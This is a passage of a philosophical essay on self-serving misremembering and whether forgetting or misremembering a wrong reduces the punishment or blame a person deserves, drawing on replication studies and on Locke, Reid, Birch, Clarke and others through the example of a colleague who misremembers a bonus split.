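Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, also retested the 2016 paper. They let social scientists bet on which of 41 online experiments would replicate, then repeated the 12 with the best odds, the 12 with the worst and two picked at random. Kouchaki and Gino's experiment was among the 12 with the worst odds, and it failed to replicate with 584 participants, compared with 258 in the original. Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one result from each paper,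 and caution that a failure doesn't necessarily mean the paper's other results would fail too. FORRT's *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists these two attempts to replicate the 2016 paper as failures.

There are also questions about the data. Many Co-Authors is a website where people who published with Gino state who collected the data for each joint study. In her entry for the 2016 paper, Kouchaki says that Gino was not involved in collecting the data for Studies 1a to 5, which include the accuracy study, but was involved for Studies 6, 7a and 7b. Kouchaki says she never had the raw data for those three studies and doesn't have what she would need to reproduce the results.

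The website exists because Harvard Business School investigated Gino and concluded in 2023 that she had committed research misconduct in four papers other than the 2016 one. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025. Gino has denied falsifying data, and Kouchaki's entry contains no allegation that anyone falsified the 2016 paper's data. The reason to doubt that paper's claim about memory is that the retested results did not replicate.

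*Dishonest deed, clear conscience* (2011), an earlier paper by Lisa Shu, Gino and Max Bazerman, reported four studies in which people who behaved dishonestly, or imagined doing so, excused their dishonesty and forgot information that might have restrained them, such as moral rules. Forgetting a rule is different from misremembering an act, since Anna could forget her firm's code of conduct and still know that she kept $700.

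That paper is now in serious doubt. On its page at Many Co-Authors, Bazerman says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. In May 2025, he wrote that a direct replication of Study 2, which he had helped with, had failed and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. The journal has published an *Expression of Concern*, which warns readers about the paper without retracting it. In 2012, Shu and Gino published a separate paper on forgetting moral rules. Its page at Many Co-Authors contains no information from them about the data.

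### Victims, perpetrators and past selves

People's accounts of wrongs they committed outside the laboratory can be flattering even if every figure in them is correct. Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Sara Wotman (1990) asked people to write about a time when someone had made them angry and a time when they had made someone else angry. When writing as victims, people tended to describe the other person's behaviour as senseless and the harm as lasting, but as perpetrators they tended to describe their own behaviour as understandable and the incident as over. The same people wrote both kinds of story, so the contrast can't be explained by perpetrators being a different sort of person.

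Baumeister and his colleagues could not check what had really happened, and the two kinds of story concerned different events. Stillwell and Baumeister (1997) addressed both problems by giving everyone the same story, about a student who goes back on an offer to help another with coursework, and asking them to retell it as one of the two characters. People in both roles distorted the story to a similar degree, each in their own favour. They were playing roles rather than recalling real wrongs, but the result is a reason not to assume that the victim's memory is accurate, even when it is sincere, as Anna's colleague's memory of getting $200 may be.

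People can also protect their self-image without misremembering what they did. Stanley, Henne and De Brigard (2018), in *Remembering moral and immoral actions in constructing the self*, asked 90 people to recall three things they had done wrong and three things they had done right in the past ten years. Participants rated whether they now felt like a different person on a seven-point scale, and scored about 1.6 points higher after recalling a wrong than after recalling something right. The gap was still about 1.3 points when the researchers allowed for how long ago the events had happened. Further studies found the same for dishonesty, harm, unfairness and disloyalty, but not when participants recalled other people's actions.

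If Anna remembers the $700 but says she was a different person then, she may be right. People do change, and regret for a wrong can be the cause. None of these studies measured whether participants had really improved.

Stanley and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people judged their distant wrongs more harshly than their recent ones. If memory always made past conduct look better, older wrongs should look better than recent ones, because memory has had more time to change them. The reason may simply be that people forget their minor wrongs and remember the serious ones, so the old wrongs that come to mind really were worse. Either way, the finding is hard to square with a general tendency for wrongs to look better as they get older.

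Memories of grave crimes don't seem to simply fade either. Evans and colleagues (2007) interviewed 105 convicted criminals, and about half had unwanted, repetitive memories of what they had done. Woodworth and colleagues (2009) found that 50 convicted murderers remembered their killings more vividly than a happy event. These people had not forgotten their crimes, though vivid memories can still be wrong.

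### How large and how general is the effect?

Across everyone in the four experiments where people divided money freely, Carlson and colleagues found average biases of between d = 0.13 and d = 0.23. Among standard-breakers alone, the range was 0.30 to 0.54. If one standard-breaker and one other participant were picked at random, the standard-breaker's error would be the more flattering one more often than the other person's, by 14 percentage points in Experiment 3, 24 in Experiment 4a and 35 in Experiment 2. The groups differed, but many standard-breakers could still have had accurate memories, and many other people could have had flattering ones.

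Anna's colleague therefore can't conclude much from the fact that she broke her own standard. That makes a flattering error somewhat more likely, but it doesn't show that a wish caused her to remember an even split. Whether such a wish would make her more to blame for the error is a separate question.

It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond small, anonymous gifts of money. The participants lived in Switzerland and the United States, and Crockett cautioned that other cultures might differ. Carlson and colleagues tested memory after minutes, while Anna could have forgotten more and retold the story many times in five years. Her colleague also knows what she did and can contradict her, whereas the strangers in the experiments never met the person who had short-changed them. Carlson and colleagues suggest that people may remember a serious or witnessed wrong better, because it causes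 stronger emotions, and may protect themselves in another way, such as by deciding that everyone else is just as bad.

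## Must wrongdoers remember an act to deserve punishment for it?

Whatever caused Anna's error, she now sincerely believes that she gave her colleague $500. If people deserve punishment only for acts they remember, she may no longer deserve even a reprimand for keeping $700. McDougal (2024) writes in *Amnesia and Punishment* that philosophers have largely overlooked offenders with amnesia, and that those who discuss them tend to think desert depends on memory. The best-known argument for that view, now more than three hundred years old, fails, though there may be a good case for showing mercy to people who can't remember what they did.

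### Locke's argument

John Locke gave the argument in a chapter he added to *An essay concerning human understanding* in 1694. He distinguishes a man, a living human animal, from a person, a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times. If the soul of a prince, with its consciousness of the prince's past life, entered the body of a cobbler, other people would see the same man, the cobbler. But he would be the same person as the prince and accountable only for what the prince had done.

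Locke calls "person" a forensic term, meaning that we use it to assign actions and the credit or blame for them. He holds that a past act is someone's own because she is conscious of it. If Locke were as conscious of having seen Noah's flood as he was of seeing the Thames overflow last winter, he would be the same self who saw the flood. He would also be as accountable for an act done a thousand years ago, if he were conscious of it, as for one done a moment ago. But if waking Socrates was never conscious of what sleeping Socrates thought, punishing him for it would be like punishing a man for what his twin did.

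The argument has three steps:

1. It is just to punish a person only for what that same person did.
2. Someone is the same person as a past wrongdoer only if her consciousness reaches back to what the wrongdoer did.
3. So if she can never again be conscious of the act, she is not the person who did it, and it is unjust to punish her.

Even on Locke's theory, ordinary forgetting doesn't make Anna a different person. Locke is discussing memories lost "beyond a possibility of retrieving them", and he notes that people sometimes recover a memory after twenty years. Anna is still the person who kept the $700 if an old bank statement would bring back her memory of that afternoon, but she may not be if nothing would. Neither she nor her colleague can easily tell whether the memory is recoverable.

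For support, Locke points out that the law does not punish the sober man for what the madman did, and that people say a madman is "not himself". But the sober man may have nothing to answer for because the madman lacked control over what he was doing, or awareness of it. Anna had that control and awareness when she divided the money.

Locke also asks how punishing a man for something he did in another life, of which he could have no consciousness, would differ from creating him miserable. It might feel no different to him, but desert depends on what a person did, and people can deserve things without being able to tell that they do. Pruss (2025), in *Punishment and amnesia*, makes this point with the example of someone whose heroic act causes her to forget it. Amnesia doesn't automatically cancel the reward she deserves, and Pruss concludes that it doesn't automatically cancel deserved punishment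 either. One could reply that punishment needs a stronger justification than reward because it hurts. But Locke gives the same account of both, so he would have to say that the hero deserves nothing.

### Drunkenness and mistaken consciousness

Courts punish people for what they did when drunk, even if they remember none of it. Locke thinks this is just, but only because courts can prove what the drunk man did, while he can't prove that he has no consciousness of it and might be pretending. Locke thinks it reasonable to expect that on the Day of Judgment, when there are no more secrets, nobody will have to answer for "what he knows nothing of".

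It seems to follow that a court with a perfect test of memory should let the drunk man off. A better reason to punish him is that, while sober, he chose to get drunk, knowing what he tends to do when drunk. IAI's *Memory, Identity, and Responsibility* suggests that Locke could accept a version of this by treating the sober man as a different person from the drunk one but a kind of accomplice, since he knowingly brought the drunk one into existence. This reasoning doesn't apply to Anna, who was sober when she divided the money. On Locke's view, her colleague may treat her as though she remembers, because he can't tell whether she is lying, but she might not deserve it.

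Locke also worries about the opposite error. Consciousness of a past act is a present representation of it, and he sees no way to rule out that a thinking being might represent as its own an act that someone else did, or that nobody did. He trusts that God, being good, would not let anyone be punished because of such a "fatal error". Calling this an error is odd, because if being conscious of an act were enough to make someone the person who did it, she would be the right person to punish. Locke seems to assume that something other than consciousness determines who did what.

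### Did Locke mean memory?

Scholars disagree about whether Locke's "consciousness" means memory. In *Locke on Personal Identity*, Weinberg (2011) describes three interpretations of the term: memory, a person's taking mental states as her own, or the distinctive experience of her own thinking. In *The Secrets of All Hearts*, Strawson (2015) calls the memory interpretation a mistake and one of the main reasons people wrongly find Locke's account circular and inconsistent.

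The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* describes two of the alternatives. Margaret Atherton thinks that a Lockean person is a single centre of consciousness, which continues when her memories change, much as an animal's life continues when its matter changes. On this interpretation, Anna is still the person who kept the $700. Kenneth Winkler thinks that a person extends back to the acts she takes to be her own, though she can't choose which those are. Anna takes dividing the bonus to be her own act, but not keeping $700, so it is less clear whether she is the person who kept it on Winkler's interpretation.

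If Atherton is right, Locke may never have held that people must remember an act to deserve punishment for it. But Locke also writes that whatever he can't recollect and make his own by consciousness belongs to him no more than if someone else had done it. That is hard to read as anything but a claim about memory, and his critics attacked it.

### Objection 1: Butler on circularity

Joseph Butler, an English bishop, replied in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736) that being conscious of one's identity with a past person presupposes that identity, so the consciousness can't create the identity. In the same way, knowing something presupposes that it is true and can't make it true. Anna can remember keeping the money only if she is the person who kept it. Otherwise she only seems to remember. We therefore can't use her memory to settle whether she is that person. The historian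 of philosophy Michael Ayers points out that Leibniz had made much the same objection earlier.

Locke's defenders could try to avoid the circle by defining memory without mentioning whose experience it was. They could adapt the causal theory of memory so that it requires only the right link to some past experience, whoever had it. They could also count anything a person sincerely seems to remember as a memory. That definition isn't circular either, but it would make people guilty of whatever they falsely remember doing.

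Butler also observes that remembering or forgetting can't change the past. Anna typed in 700, even though she remembers it differently. But this doesn't show that she still deserves punishment, because someone could accept that she did it, and that she is still the same person, while holding that people stop deserving punishment once they no longer remember the act. Butler's objection works against Locke's account of identity, but a memory requirement need not depend on that account.

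### Objection 2: Reid's brave officer

In his objection of 1785, Thomas Reid describes a general who was flogged as a schoolboy for robbing an orchard. When he captured an enemy standard as a young officer, he still remembered the flogging. As a general, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging.

Suppose that a person is the same as someone in the past if, and only if, she remembers what that person did or experienced. Then:

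1. The general remembers capturing the standard, so he is the same person as the young officer.
2. The young officer remembered the flogging, so he is the same person as the boy.
3. Identity is transitive, which means that it carries over from one link to the next. The general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general is the same person as the boy.
4. The general does not remember the flogging, so he is not the same person as the boy.

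The third and fourth steps contradict each other. If nobody had caught the boy, the general would both deserve and not deserve punishment for robbing the orchard. Anna may have remembered the $700 a year after the split. If she now remembers that year but not the $700, the theory also implies that she both is and isn't the person who kept it.

The usual reply is that memories can connect people in overlapping chains. The general need not remember the boy's flogging, as long as he remembers being the officer and the officer remembered being the boy. This removes the fourth step, and the contradiction with it.

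But it also removes the reason for thinking that people must remember an act to deserve punishment for it. The chain connects the general to the boy, so the general is accountable for the orchard even though he has forgotten it, and the same reasoning applies to Anna. It also applies to Locke's drunk man. Suppose he starts drinking at eight, breaks a window at midnight, and by morning remembers nothing after eight. At midnight he still remembered eight o'clock, so the man at midnight is the same person as the man at eight, who is the same person as the man in the morning. The man in the morning therefore broke the window and has to answer for it, even though he will never remember it. This conclusion is consistent with Locke's theory of identity but contradicts his view about the Day of Judgment.

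### Objection 3: Leibniz on testimony

In *New Essays Concerning Human Understanding*, his reply to Locke, Leibniz mentions a man called Sleidan who is said to have forgotten, before he died, everything he knew. Leibniz says Sleidan would still have been the same man if he had become young again and relearned it all. Locke could agree, since he thinks the same man can be different persons.

Leibniz's point about testimony is harder for Locke to accept. If illness wiped out part of a person's memory, other people could tell him what he had done during the period he forgot. Leibniz thought it could be just to punish him on their word if he had done wrong deliberately. Anna's colleague can likewise tell her about the $700, and the bank can confirm it.

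Locke's remark about the drunk man suggests that a person shouldn't answer for what he knows nothing of, so learning about the act from testimony might be enough for Anna to deserve punishment. Elsewhere, though, Locke requires a person to be conscious of the act as her own, and reading about it on a bank statement wouldn't give Anna that consciousness. It isn't obvious why this difference should matter to whether she deserves punishment. If Anna accepts the bank statement, she knows what she did and who lost by it, and can see that it was unfair. The main thing she still lacks is any memory of why she did it.

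Testimony is less likely to convince people who misremember, because they have a memory that contradicts it. Anna may reasonably think her colleague is mistaken, and it might take the bank statement to persuade her. She is therefore harder to convince, but that doesn't change what she deserves if she did keep the money.

### Birch's case for memory

A modern version of the memory requirement avoids most of these objections because it doesn't base personal identity on memory. In *Memory and Punishment*, Birch (2000) argues that people responsible for a wrong when they commit it don't necessarily stay responsible for it. To remain responsible, and so liable to punishment, they must remember committing the wrong, as well as themselves and their lives at the time.

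Birch argues against non-reductionists, philosophers who think being the same person over time involves more than physical and psychological connections. He says many of them think responsibility attaches to a person when she acts and never diminishes, unless some mental catastrophe destroys her capacity for it. On this view, she would still be responsible if an accident destroyed her memory of the relevant period but left the rest of her mind intact. Birch thinks she would no longer be responsible, even if her character and moral beliefs were substantially the same and she remembered most of the rest of her life.

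Even if Birch is right that responsibility can end, it isn't clear why losing a memory should end it. A change of character could end it instead, but Birch's offender hasn't changed. If he was a cruel man who thought cruelty was fine, he still is, and he may be ready to do the same again. It would be odd if he deserved no punishment while a reformed offender who remembered her crime was still liable to it.

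Birch connects the requirement to retributivism, the view that punishment is justified because wrongdoers deserve it. He thinks retributivists must take account of memory for their view to be coherent. One defense of this is that retributive punishment is a response to what the offender did, and if she doesn't remember the act, she can't understand the punishment as a response to something she did. But as Leibniz saw, other people can tell her what she did. And if she still can't understand, that might be a reason not to punish her without being a reason to think she doesn't deserve it.

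Intuitions about particular cases don't clearly favour Birch either. The Uehiro Centre's *Punishment and Memory*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, describes Forgetful, a woman who functions normally but has permanently forgotten a violent crime she committed. The post suggests that most people would find it acceptable to punish her. It also describes two women with severe dementia: Demented, who remembers nothing of her past, and Tenacious, who is just like Demented except that she vividly remembers her crime. It suggests that fewer people would object to punishing Tenacious than Demented. These are guesses, not survey results, but if they are right, people do give some weight to memory, though not in the way Birch does. On his view, Tenacious is not liable, because she can't remember what her life was like at the time.

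### How much would Anna have to remember?

Birch's main example is someone who has lost her memory of a whole period. Anna, however, remembers the firm, the project and her colleague, and even seems to remember dividing the bonus. She meets Birch's condition if remembering a wrongful act only requires remembering an act that was in fact wrong, but not if it requires remembering what made the act wrong, because in her memory she did nothing unfair.

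On the first interpretation, Anna would no longer be responsible for the division if she had forgotten it entirely, but she is still responsible if she remembers a false version of it. It is hard to see why recalling the screen and the form should make her deserve a reprimand when she doesn't recall the unfairness, since she can't see what the reprimand is for in either case.

So a defender of the memory requirement should probably prefer the second interpretation, but it causes trouble when memories are partly right. Suppose Anna remembers keeping $600. She knows she took more than her half, but she thinks the excess was $100 when it was $200. If she deserves a reprimand only for the $100 she remembers, then what she deserves will change whenever her memory of the figure does. If she deserves a reprimand for the full $200, then she can deserve one for money she doesn't remember taking, and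 we need some reason why she couldn't deserve one for all $200 if she remembered none of it.

Or suppose she remembers the $700 correctly but also seems to remember her colleague agreeing to it, and so sees nothing wrong in what she did. On the second interpretation, this false memory would also relieve her of responsibility. A person could then stop deserving punishment for an act she remembers in detail, just because she now falsely remembers an excuse for it.

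### Forgetting on purpose

McDougal argues that the case for the memory requirement rests on implausible assumptions. Two that look implausible are Locke's assumption that memory determines who someone is and the idea that people can understand their punishment only if they remember the crime. McDougal also objects that the requirement would let offenders manipulate how much punishment they deserve. If Anna had taken a forgetting pill on her way home and woken up remembering nothing about the split, she would deserve no reprimand for it under the requirement, however greedy she had been.

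It can be acceptable for wrongdoers to affect what they deserve. Some people think that sincere repentance reduces the punishment a person deserves, and wrongdoers can try to repent. But repentance requires Anna to face what she did, and the pill lets her avoid doing so. It seems wrong that she could deserve less punishment by taking a pill that neither makes her a better person nor helps her colleague.

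A defender of the memory requirement might answer that Anna is to blame for taking the pill. She is, but taking the pill is a different wrong from the one it made her forget. If she took it after killing someone, a punishment that fitted only taking the pill would be far too light. And if she also forgot taking the pill, the memory requirement would protect her from punishment for both wrongs.

The defender could instead make an exception for deliberate forgetting, so that people stop deserving punishment only if they forget the act innocently. Bernecker similarly says that innocent memory loss may mitigate responsibility but deliberate loss does not. The exception deals with the pill case, but it gives up the claim that people must always remember an act to deserve punishment for it. It also doesn't resolve the cases of the hero with amnesia and the general, who both forgot innocently. The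 defender would still have to explain why innocent forgetting cancels the general's desert but not the hero's.

People can also lose a memory for selfish reasons without planning to. Anna took no pill, but her wish to see herself as fair may have helped produce her memory of an even split, perhaps without her noticing. If so, a memory requirement with no exception for motivated misremembering would mean that she deserves less punishment because she wanted to look good to herself, while a more honest person who still remembered the $700 would go on deserving a reprimand. With the exception, her colleague would have to know what caused her error before he could tell what she deserves, and experiments on selfish memory can't establish the cause in one person's case.

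### Desert and mercy

Many people still feel uneasy about punishing someone who can't remember her crime. McDougal explains this by appealing to mercy, which means treating someone less harshly than she deserves, out of concern for her. We can therefore favor mercy without denying that she deserves punishment. McDougal argues for mercy when people with amnesia can't access their past motives, because they can't fully understand their own part in bringing the punishment on themselves and can't fit their decisions into a satisfying story of their lives.

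One case tests this explanation. A prisoner has permanently forgotten her crime, but the diary she kept at the time records why she did it and what she hoped to gain. When she reads it, she recognises her own way of thinking and understands how she ended up in prison. If forgetting had cancelled her desert, the diary would make no difference, since she still doesn't remember the crime. But punishing her seems much less troubling after she has read it. That supports McDougal, though someone who cares mainly about memory might not share the reaction.

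Anna seems to meet both conditions. She can't recall why she kept $700, and may even falsely remember wanting to be fair. A reprimand would look to her like a mistake by her firm. It also wouldn't fit the story she tells about her life, in which she treated her colleague well. A person with amnesia could fill the gap in her story with an explanation, but Anna would first have to give up her version of events. So her false memory may strengthen the case for mercy, at least until she accepts the evidence.

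How much mercy Anna should get is a separate question that depends partly on how severe her punishment is. Prisoners may face years of suffering that they can't connect to anything they remember, but Anna faces an unpleasant conversation. Showing her the bank statement before the reprimand might help her more than cancelling the reprimand. If she had caused her own false memory by avoiding the evidence, she would also have a weaker claim to mercy, although she would understand the reprimand no better.

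People with good memories often don't know their own motives either, which is a difficulty for McDougal. Even if Anna remembered the $700, she might confabulate a reason for it, much as participants did in the choice blindness experiments. If not knowing one's motives is a ground for mercy, it may apply to a great many wrongdoers who remember exactly what they did. McDougal could accept this and say that people with amnesia usually understand even less, but then they differ from everyone else only in degree. The second ground seems to matter less for people who don't think of their lives as stories.

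### False memories of guilt

A separate question is whether remembering an act is ever enough to deserve punishment for it. Suppose another employee, Ruth, divided a bonus evenly but sincerely remembers keeping $700. She feels guilty and thinks she deserves a reprimand. If remembering were enough, she would deserve one, even though she did nothing wrong and her colleague got his full share.

The same problem arises for people who did do something wrong. If Anna came to remember keeping $800, she would deserve a reprimand for taking $300 more than her half, when she took only $200 more. Memory can err in this direction too, since people sometimes judge their past selves more harshly than the evidence warrants.

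Locke comes close to holding that remembering an act is enough to deserve punishment for it. He writes that anyone who found himself conscious of the actions of Nestor, a king in Homer, would find himself the same person as Nestor. Prospect's *Punishment and memory* (2009) draws the conclusion that if doctors could transplant memories, the man who received the memories of a crime would be the one to punish. That man would remember a crime that somebody committed, but nobody kept the $700 that Ruth remembers keeping. So even on Locke's theory, there is no past wrongdoer she could be the same person as.

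The obvious repair is to count only genuine memories. In the comments on the Uehiro Centre's post, the philosopher Theron Pummer discusses someone who acquires a criminal's memories from a machine. He thinks the machine is the wrong kind of cause, because no wrongful act by her, or by any earlier person she is continuous with, produced the memories. The repair gives the right answer about Ruth, whose memory doesn't come from any act of keeping $700.

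But for ordinary people like Anna and Ruth, the repair makes memory unnecessary. To find out whether Ruth's memory is genuine, her firm has to find out whether she kept the money. Once it knows that she didn't, it knows that she deserves no reprimand, whatever she remembers. Her memory was bad evidence of what she had done. Studies of false confession show that a sincere confession can be bad evidence for the same reason. Anna's sincere denial is also bad evidence, because the payment record shows that she kept $700.

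## Does blameworthiness fade over time?

Anna was to blame when she kept the $700 five years ago, and misremembering it probably doesn't cancel what she deserves. But she may be less to blame for it now. Clarke thinks nothing that happens after an act can make a person less blameworthy for it. Other philosophers think wrongdoers become less blameworthy as their characters change, as they feel guilty, or as they receive the harm they deserve.

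### Clarke's case for permanence

Both sides agree it will always be true that Anna was blameworthy on the afternoon she typed in the figures, but it doesn't follow that she will always be blameworthy. Khoury and Matheson compare this with being a fast swimmer. If someone swims fast at twenty, it will always be true that she was a fast swimmer at twenty, but she may not be one at eighty.

Clarke defends the stronger claim, that Anna will always be blameworthy. He starts from criminal guilt. A thief who has served her sentence may owe nothing more, but she is as guilty of the theft as she was on the day she committed it. Clarke thinks moral guilt is similar, and argues roughly as follows:

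1. If Anna is guilty of a moral offence, she will always be guilty of it.
2. If she is guilty of it, she is to blame for it, which means that she is worthy of blame.
3. So she will always be worthy of blame, and some possible instance of blaming her for it will always be fitting.

This doesn't mean Anna will always deserve punishment, or that anyone should go on blaming her. Clarke thinks it can be mean-spirited to keep blaming someone who has felt remorse and made amends. He also accepts that anger can reasonably fade. In an example he takes from Jules Coleman and Alexander Sarch, Mr Anderson berates ten-year-old Megan because her ball rolled into his flowerbed. He never apologises, but it would be unreasonable for Megan to resent him as much at forty as she did at ten. Clarke thinks this is because Megan has had so long to get over it, and that Mr Anderson is still just as much to blame.

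The weakest step in the argument is the move from being guilty to being worthy of blame. In *Deserved Guilt and Blameworthiness over Time*, Carlsson accepts that Anna will always be guilty, if that means only that she did wrong with enough control and awareness. But he doesn't think this settles whether it is appropriate to blame her today. A thief is still guilty after serving her sentence, but keeping her in prison would no longer be appropriate.

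Matheson supports this with the case of a woman who commits a minor theft. She later feels guilty, apologises, compensates the victim and changes so much that she would no longer consider stealing, and the victim forgives her. If she is still as blameworthy as ever, there must be some fitting way to hold the theft against her, but Matheson can't find one. She has made amends, so nobody can fittingly demand more. She is trustworthy again, so distrust doesn't fit either. And telling her "you did wrong, but you've put it right" wouldn't sting, which he thinks blame has to do.

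Clarke, in *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?*, replies that what is fitting depends partly on who is doing the blaming. Suppose a friend of the thief knows how much she has done to put things right, but has never confronted her about the theft. He still intends to tell her what he thinks of it, and he won't carry on as if it never happened until he has. Clarke thinks this attitude can be fitting. That seems plausible, but suppose the friend holds the theft against her exactly as much as he would if she had never put anything right. He then seems mistaken about her. Clarke has to deny this, because he thinks her later conduct doesn't make her less blameworthy.

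### Psychological connections

Khoury and Matheson think that to blame someone is to represent her as having a flaw now, so whether Anna is still blameworthy depends on what she is like now. On their view, it depends on how many direct psychological connections remain between her and her earlier self. A belief or desire is a direct connection if she has kept it since the act. A memory is one if it is of her experience of the act and that experience caused it in the right way. Being the same person isn't enough, because a person can survive the loss of every psychological feature that once distinguished her from other people. Overlapping chains of memory, like the one that links Reid's general to the boy, aren't enough either.

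Khoury and Matheson give the example of Leon, a ruthless conquistador who massacres the native inhabitants of an island when he is 30. He drinks from a well that lets him live for centuries, and he changes as people normally do, but for much longer. At 530, he has the psychology of a moral saint and no memory of the massacre. Khoury and Matheson think he is no longer blameworthy for it, because none of the attitudes that led to it remain. On their view, a wrongdoer who keeps all the relevant psychological connections to his earlier self stays fully blameworthy, and one who keeps some of them is partly blameworthy. They don't say how quickly blameworthiness falls as connections disappear.

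They also don't settle which connections count, though they mention that one of them has suggested counting only connections to the psychological states involved in carrying out the act. Anna's greed and her disregard for her colleague would then count. Her memory of the afternoon presumably wouldn't, because it came from the act and so can't have led her to do it. If every distinctive connection counts, a true memory of keeping $700 would be one among many. Anna's apparent memory of sending $500 doesn't connect her to what she did, since it isn't a memory of that experience, but other things she remembers correctly may. Leon's case doesn't show how much memory matters, because he loses his memory and his bad character together.

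Carlsson objects that people can lose a flaw in the wrong way. Suppose Anna takes a pill that removes her greed, only so that nobody can fittingly blame her for the split, or she loses her greed by accident. Khoury and Matheson seem committed to saying that in either case she is no longer blameworthy, although she has never faced what she did, while Carlsson thinks she is still blameworthy.

Khoury and Matheson consider a similar worry, that a wrongdoer could escape blame by doing a bit of charity work. They reply that people can't change their beliefs and desires at will, so only deep psychological change reduces blameworthiness. This reply doesn't work for the pill, which does produce deep change. They could still insist that blaming Anna after she takes it would represent her as having a flaw she no longer has. But Clarke thinks that having committed a wrong is itself a flaw that a person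 never loses. If he is right, blame can still represent Anna accurately after the pill.

### Deserved guilt

Carlsson thinks a person is blameworthy for an act if and only if she deserves to feel guilty for it. Guilt is painful, and for most wrongs there is a limit to how much a person deserves. The more guilt she has felt, the less she still deserves, and she stops being blameworthy when she deserves no more. Apologising and making amends can also reduce the guilt she deserves. Losing the flaw that led her to act is neither necessary nor sufficient for her to stop being blameworthy.

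In support, Carlsson describes two people who commit equally serious wrongs, with the same knowledge, control and ill will. One later feels guilty and the other doesn't. The one who felt guilty seems less blameworthy now, but on Clarke's view they are equally blameworthy.

Hannah Tierney objects that people often appropriately blame wrongdoers who already feel as guilty as they should. Carlsson replies that blame can also express the victim's self-respect, which can justify blaming someone who is no longer blameworthy. This reply makes his view harder to defend, because he starts from the idea that people are blameworthy when it is appropriate to blame them, yet he has to allow that blame is sometimes appropriate for people who aren't blameworthy.

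Clarke raises a different problem, about the dead. If death is the end of a person, the dead can't feel guilty, so they don't deserve to feel guilty. On Carlsson's account, it seems to follow that Hitler isn't blameworthy for anything.

### Deserved harm

In *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, Fazeli (2026) tries to explain how blameworthiness can fade and how the dead can be blameworthy. On his account, a person is blameworthy when she deserves harm for what she did, and she becomes less blameworthy as she receives it, in particular when others blame her punitively. Harm here includes any setback to her interests, even one she doesn't feel. Fazeli argues that people still have interests after they die, and that others can therefore harm them. If Anna died without facing what she did, she could remain blameworthy, and her blameworthiness could still fade, perhaps as her reputation suffered.

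Clarke had already argued against treating blameworthiness as a debt that wrongdoers pay off by suffering. He points out that the idea of praiseworthiness getting used up has little appeal. The philosopher Douglas Portmore, though, has suggested that praise stops being fitting once a person has felt enough pride in what she did. Clarke disagrees because we can go on praising Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, without asking whether she has already had all the enjoyment she deserved from doing so. If praiseworthiness doesn't run out, it is unclear why blameworthiness would.

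One answer is that too much blame wrongs a person, while too much praise usually doesn't. Clarke himself says that undeserved blame is an injustice to its target, whereas undeserved credit is merely gratuitous. That is a reason to limit the harm Anna receives. But people can blame her privately, apparently without harming her, and it is less clear why private blame should stop being fitting once she has been harmed enough.

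Clarke also thinks that forgiveness is a problem for anyone who holds that blameworthiness can end. It is a mistake to forgive someone who isn't blameworthy. Yet many of these philosophers think that remorse and amends can end blameworthiness, and these also give victims good reasons to forgive. A wrongdoer who has earned forgiveness may therefore no longer be blameworthy, which would make forgiving them a mistake. Matheson suggests that being forgiven could be the final step that ends blameworthiness, but Clarke replies that this would let one victim make everybody else's blame unfitting. The problem is less serious if the wrongdoer's blameworthiness has only diminished, because there is still something to forgive.

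### Two versions of Anna

Comparing two versions of Anna shows how much memory matters on these views. Fair Anna has changed over the five years and would no longer take more than her share, while Selfish Anna still would. Both sincerely remember an even split. Neither has felt guilty about the $700 or made amends, and nobody has blamed either of them for it.

| What blameworthiness depends on | Fair Anna | Selfish Anna | If she remembered the $700 |
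|---|---|---|---|
| The original act alone | As blameworthy as ever | As blameworthy as ever | No difference |
| Psychological connections | Less blameworthy, perhaps not at all | As blameworthy as ever, or nearly | Slightly more blameworthy, if memory counts as a connection |
| The guilt she still deserves | As blameworthy as ever | As blameworthy as ever | No difference unless she felt guilty |
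| The harm she still deserves | As blameworthy as ever | As blameworthy as ever | No difference unless she received harm |

Only Khoury and Matheson distinguish between Fair Anna and Selfish Anna, and they do so because their characters differ. Giving both women accurate memories would change little on any of the views. If two of Anna's colleagues disagree about whether Fair Anna is still to blame, they probably disagree about whether it matters that she has changed.

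The views can also differ on Selfish Anna. Suppose she felt terrible about the split for a year, and only then began to misremember it. Carlsson could say that she has already felt all the guilt she deserved and is no longer blameworthy, even though she is as greedy as ever. For Khoury and Matheson, she is still blameworthy because she is still greedy.

In practice, Anna's colleagues may struggle to tell whether she has changed. People can feel that they have changed when they haven't, and her false memory isn't a reliable clue either. If a wish to look fair produced it, that wish might be left over from her old character, but many fair people have the same wish.

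### Can a false memory stop blameworthiness from fading?

On Carlsson's account, a false memory can stop blameworthiness from fading, because guilt is the pain of recognising what one has done. As long as Anna believes she sent her colleague $500, she can't recognise that she kept $700, so she can't feel the guilt she deserves and goes on deserving it. By contrast, Locke thought that losing all consciousness of an act could free a person from punishment for it.

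That needn't be unfair, even if she misremembers innocently, because she deserves to feel guilty for the split, which she controlled, and her false memory doesn't increase the guilt she deserves. If she remembered keeping $600, she could feel guilty about taking $100 too much. That guilt would presumably count towards the guilt she deserves, but it wouldn't be enough.

Matheson observes that people who feel guilty are usually reliving what they did, which Anna can't do. But she may not need to relive it to feel guilty. If her colleague shows her the bank statement and she believes it, she can be pained by what she now knows she did. Her guilt might be weaker than it would be with a vivid memory, and it might then take her longer to feel as much guilt as she deserves.

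A false memory is less of an obstacle on Fazeli's account. If people at the firm find out about the split and treat Anna coldly because of it, that can harm her even if she thinks they are mistaken. But her sincere denial could persuade them not to blame her, so she may receive less of the harm she deserves.

Anna also doesn't have to remember the split to become a fairer person. She might lose money to a greedy colleague and see what it is like. For Khoury and Matheson, it matters only that the attitudes behind the split are gone. Still, someone who thinks she has always been fair may see no reason to change. Matheson also suggests that wrongdoers may need to keep in mind who they were to stay reformed and keep making amends, and that this may be why they often have a duty to remember their wrongs.

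Ramsoomair (2019), in *Transformation and Exoneration*, argues that a large enough change in a person's values can undermine her responsibility for a past crime without rehabilitating her. To be rehabilitated, she has to take responsibility for the crime by making it part of the story she tells about her life. In Fair Anna's story, she split the money equally. Even if she has changed so much that she is no longer responsible for keeping the $700, she would have to learn that she kept it before she could be rehabilitated in Ramsoomair's sense.

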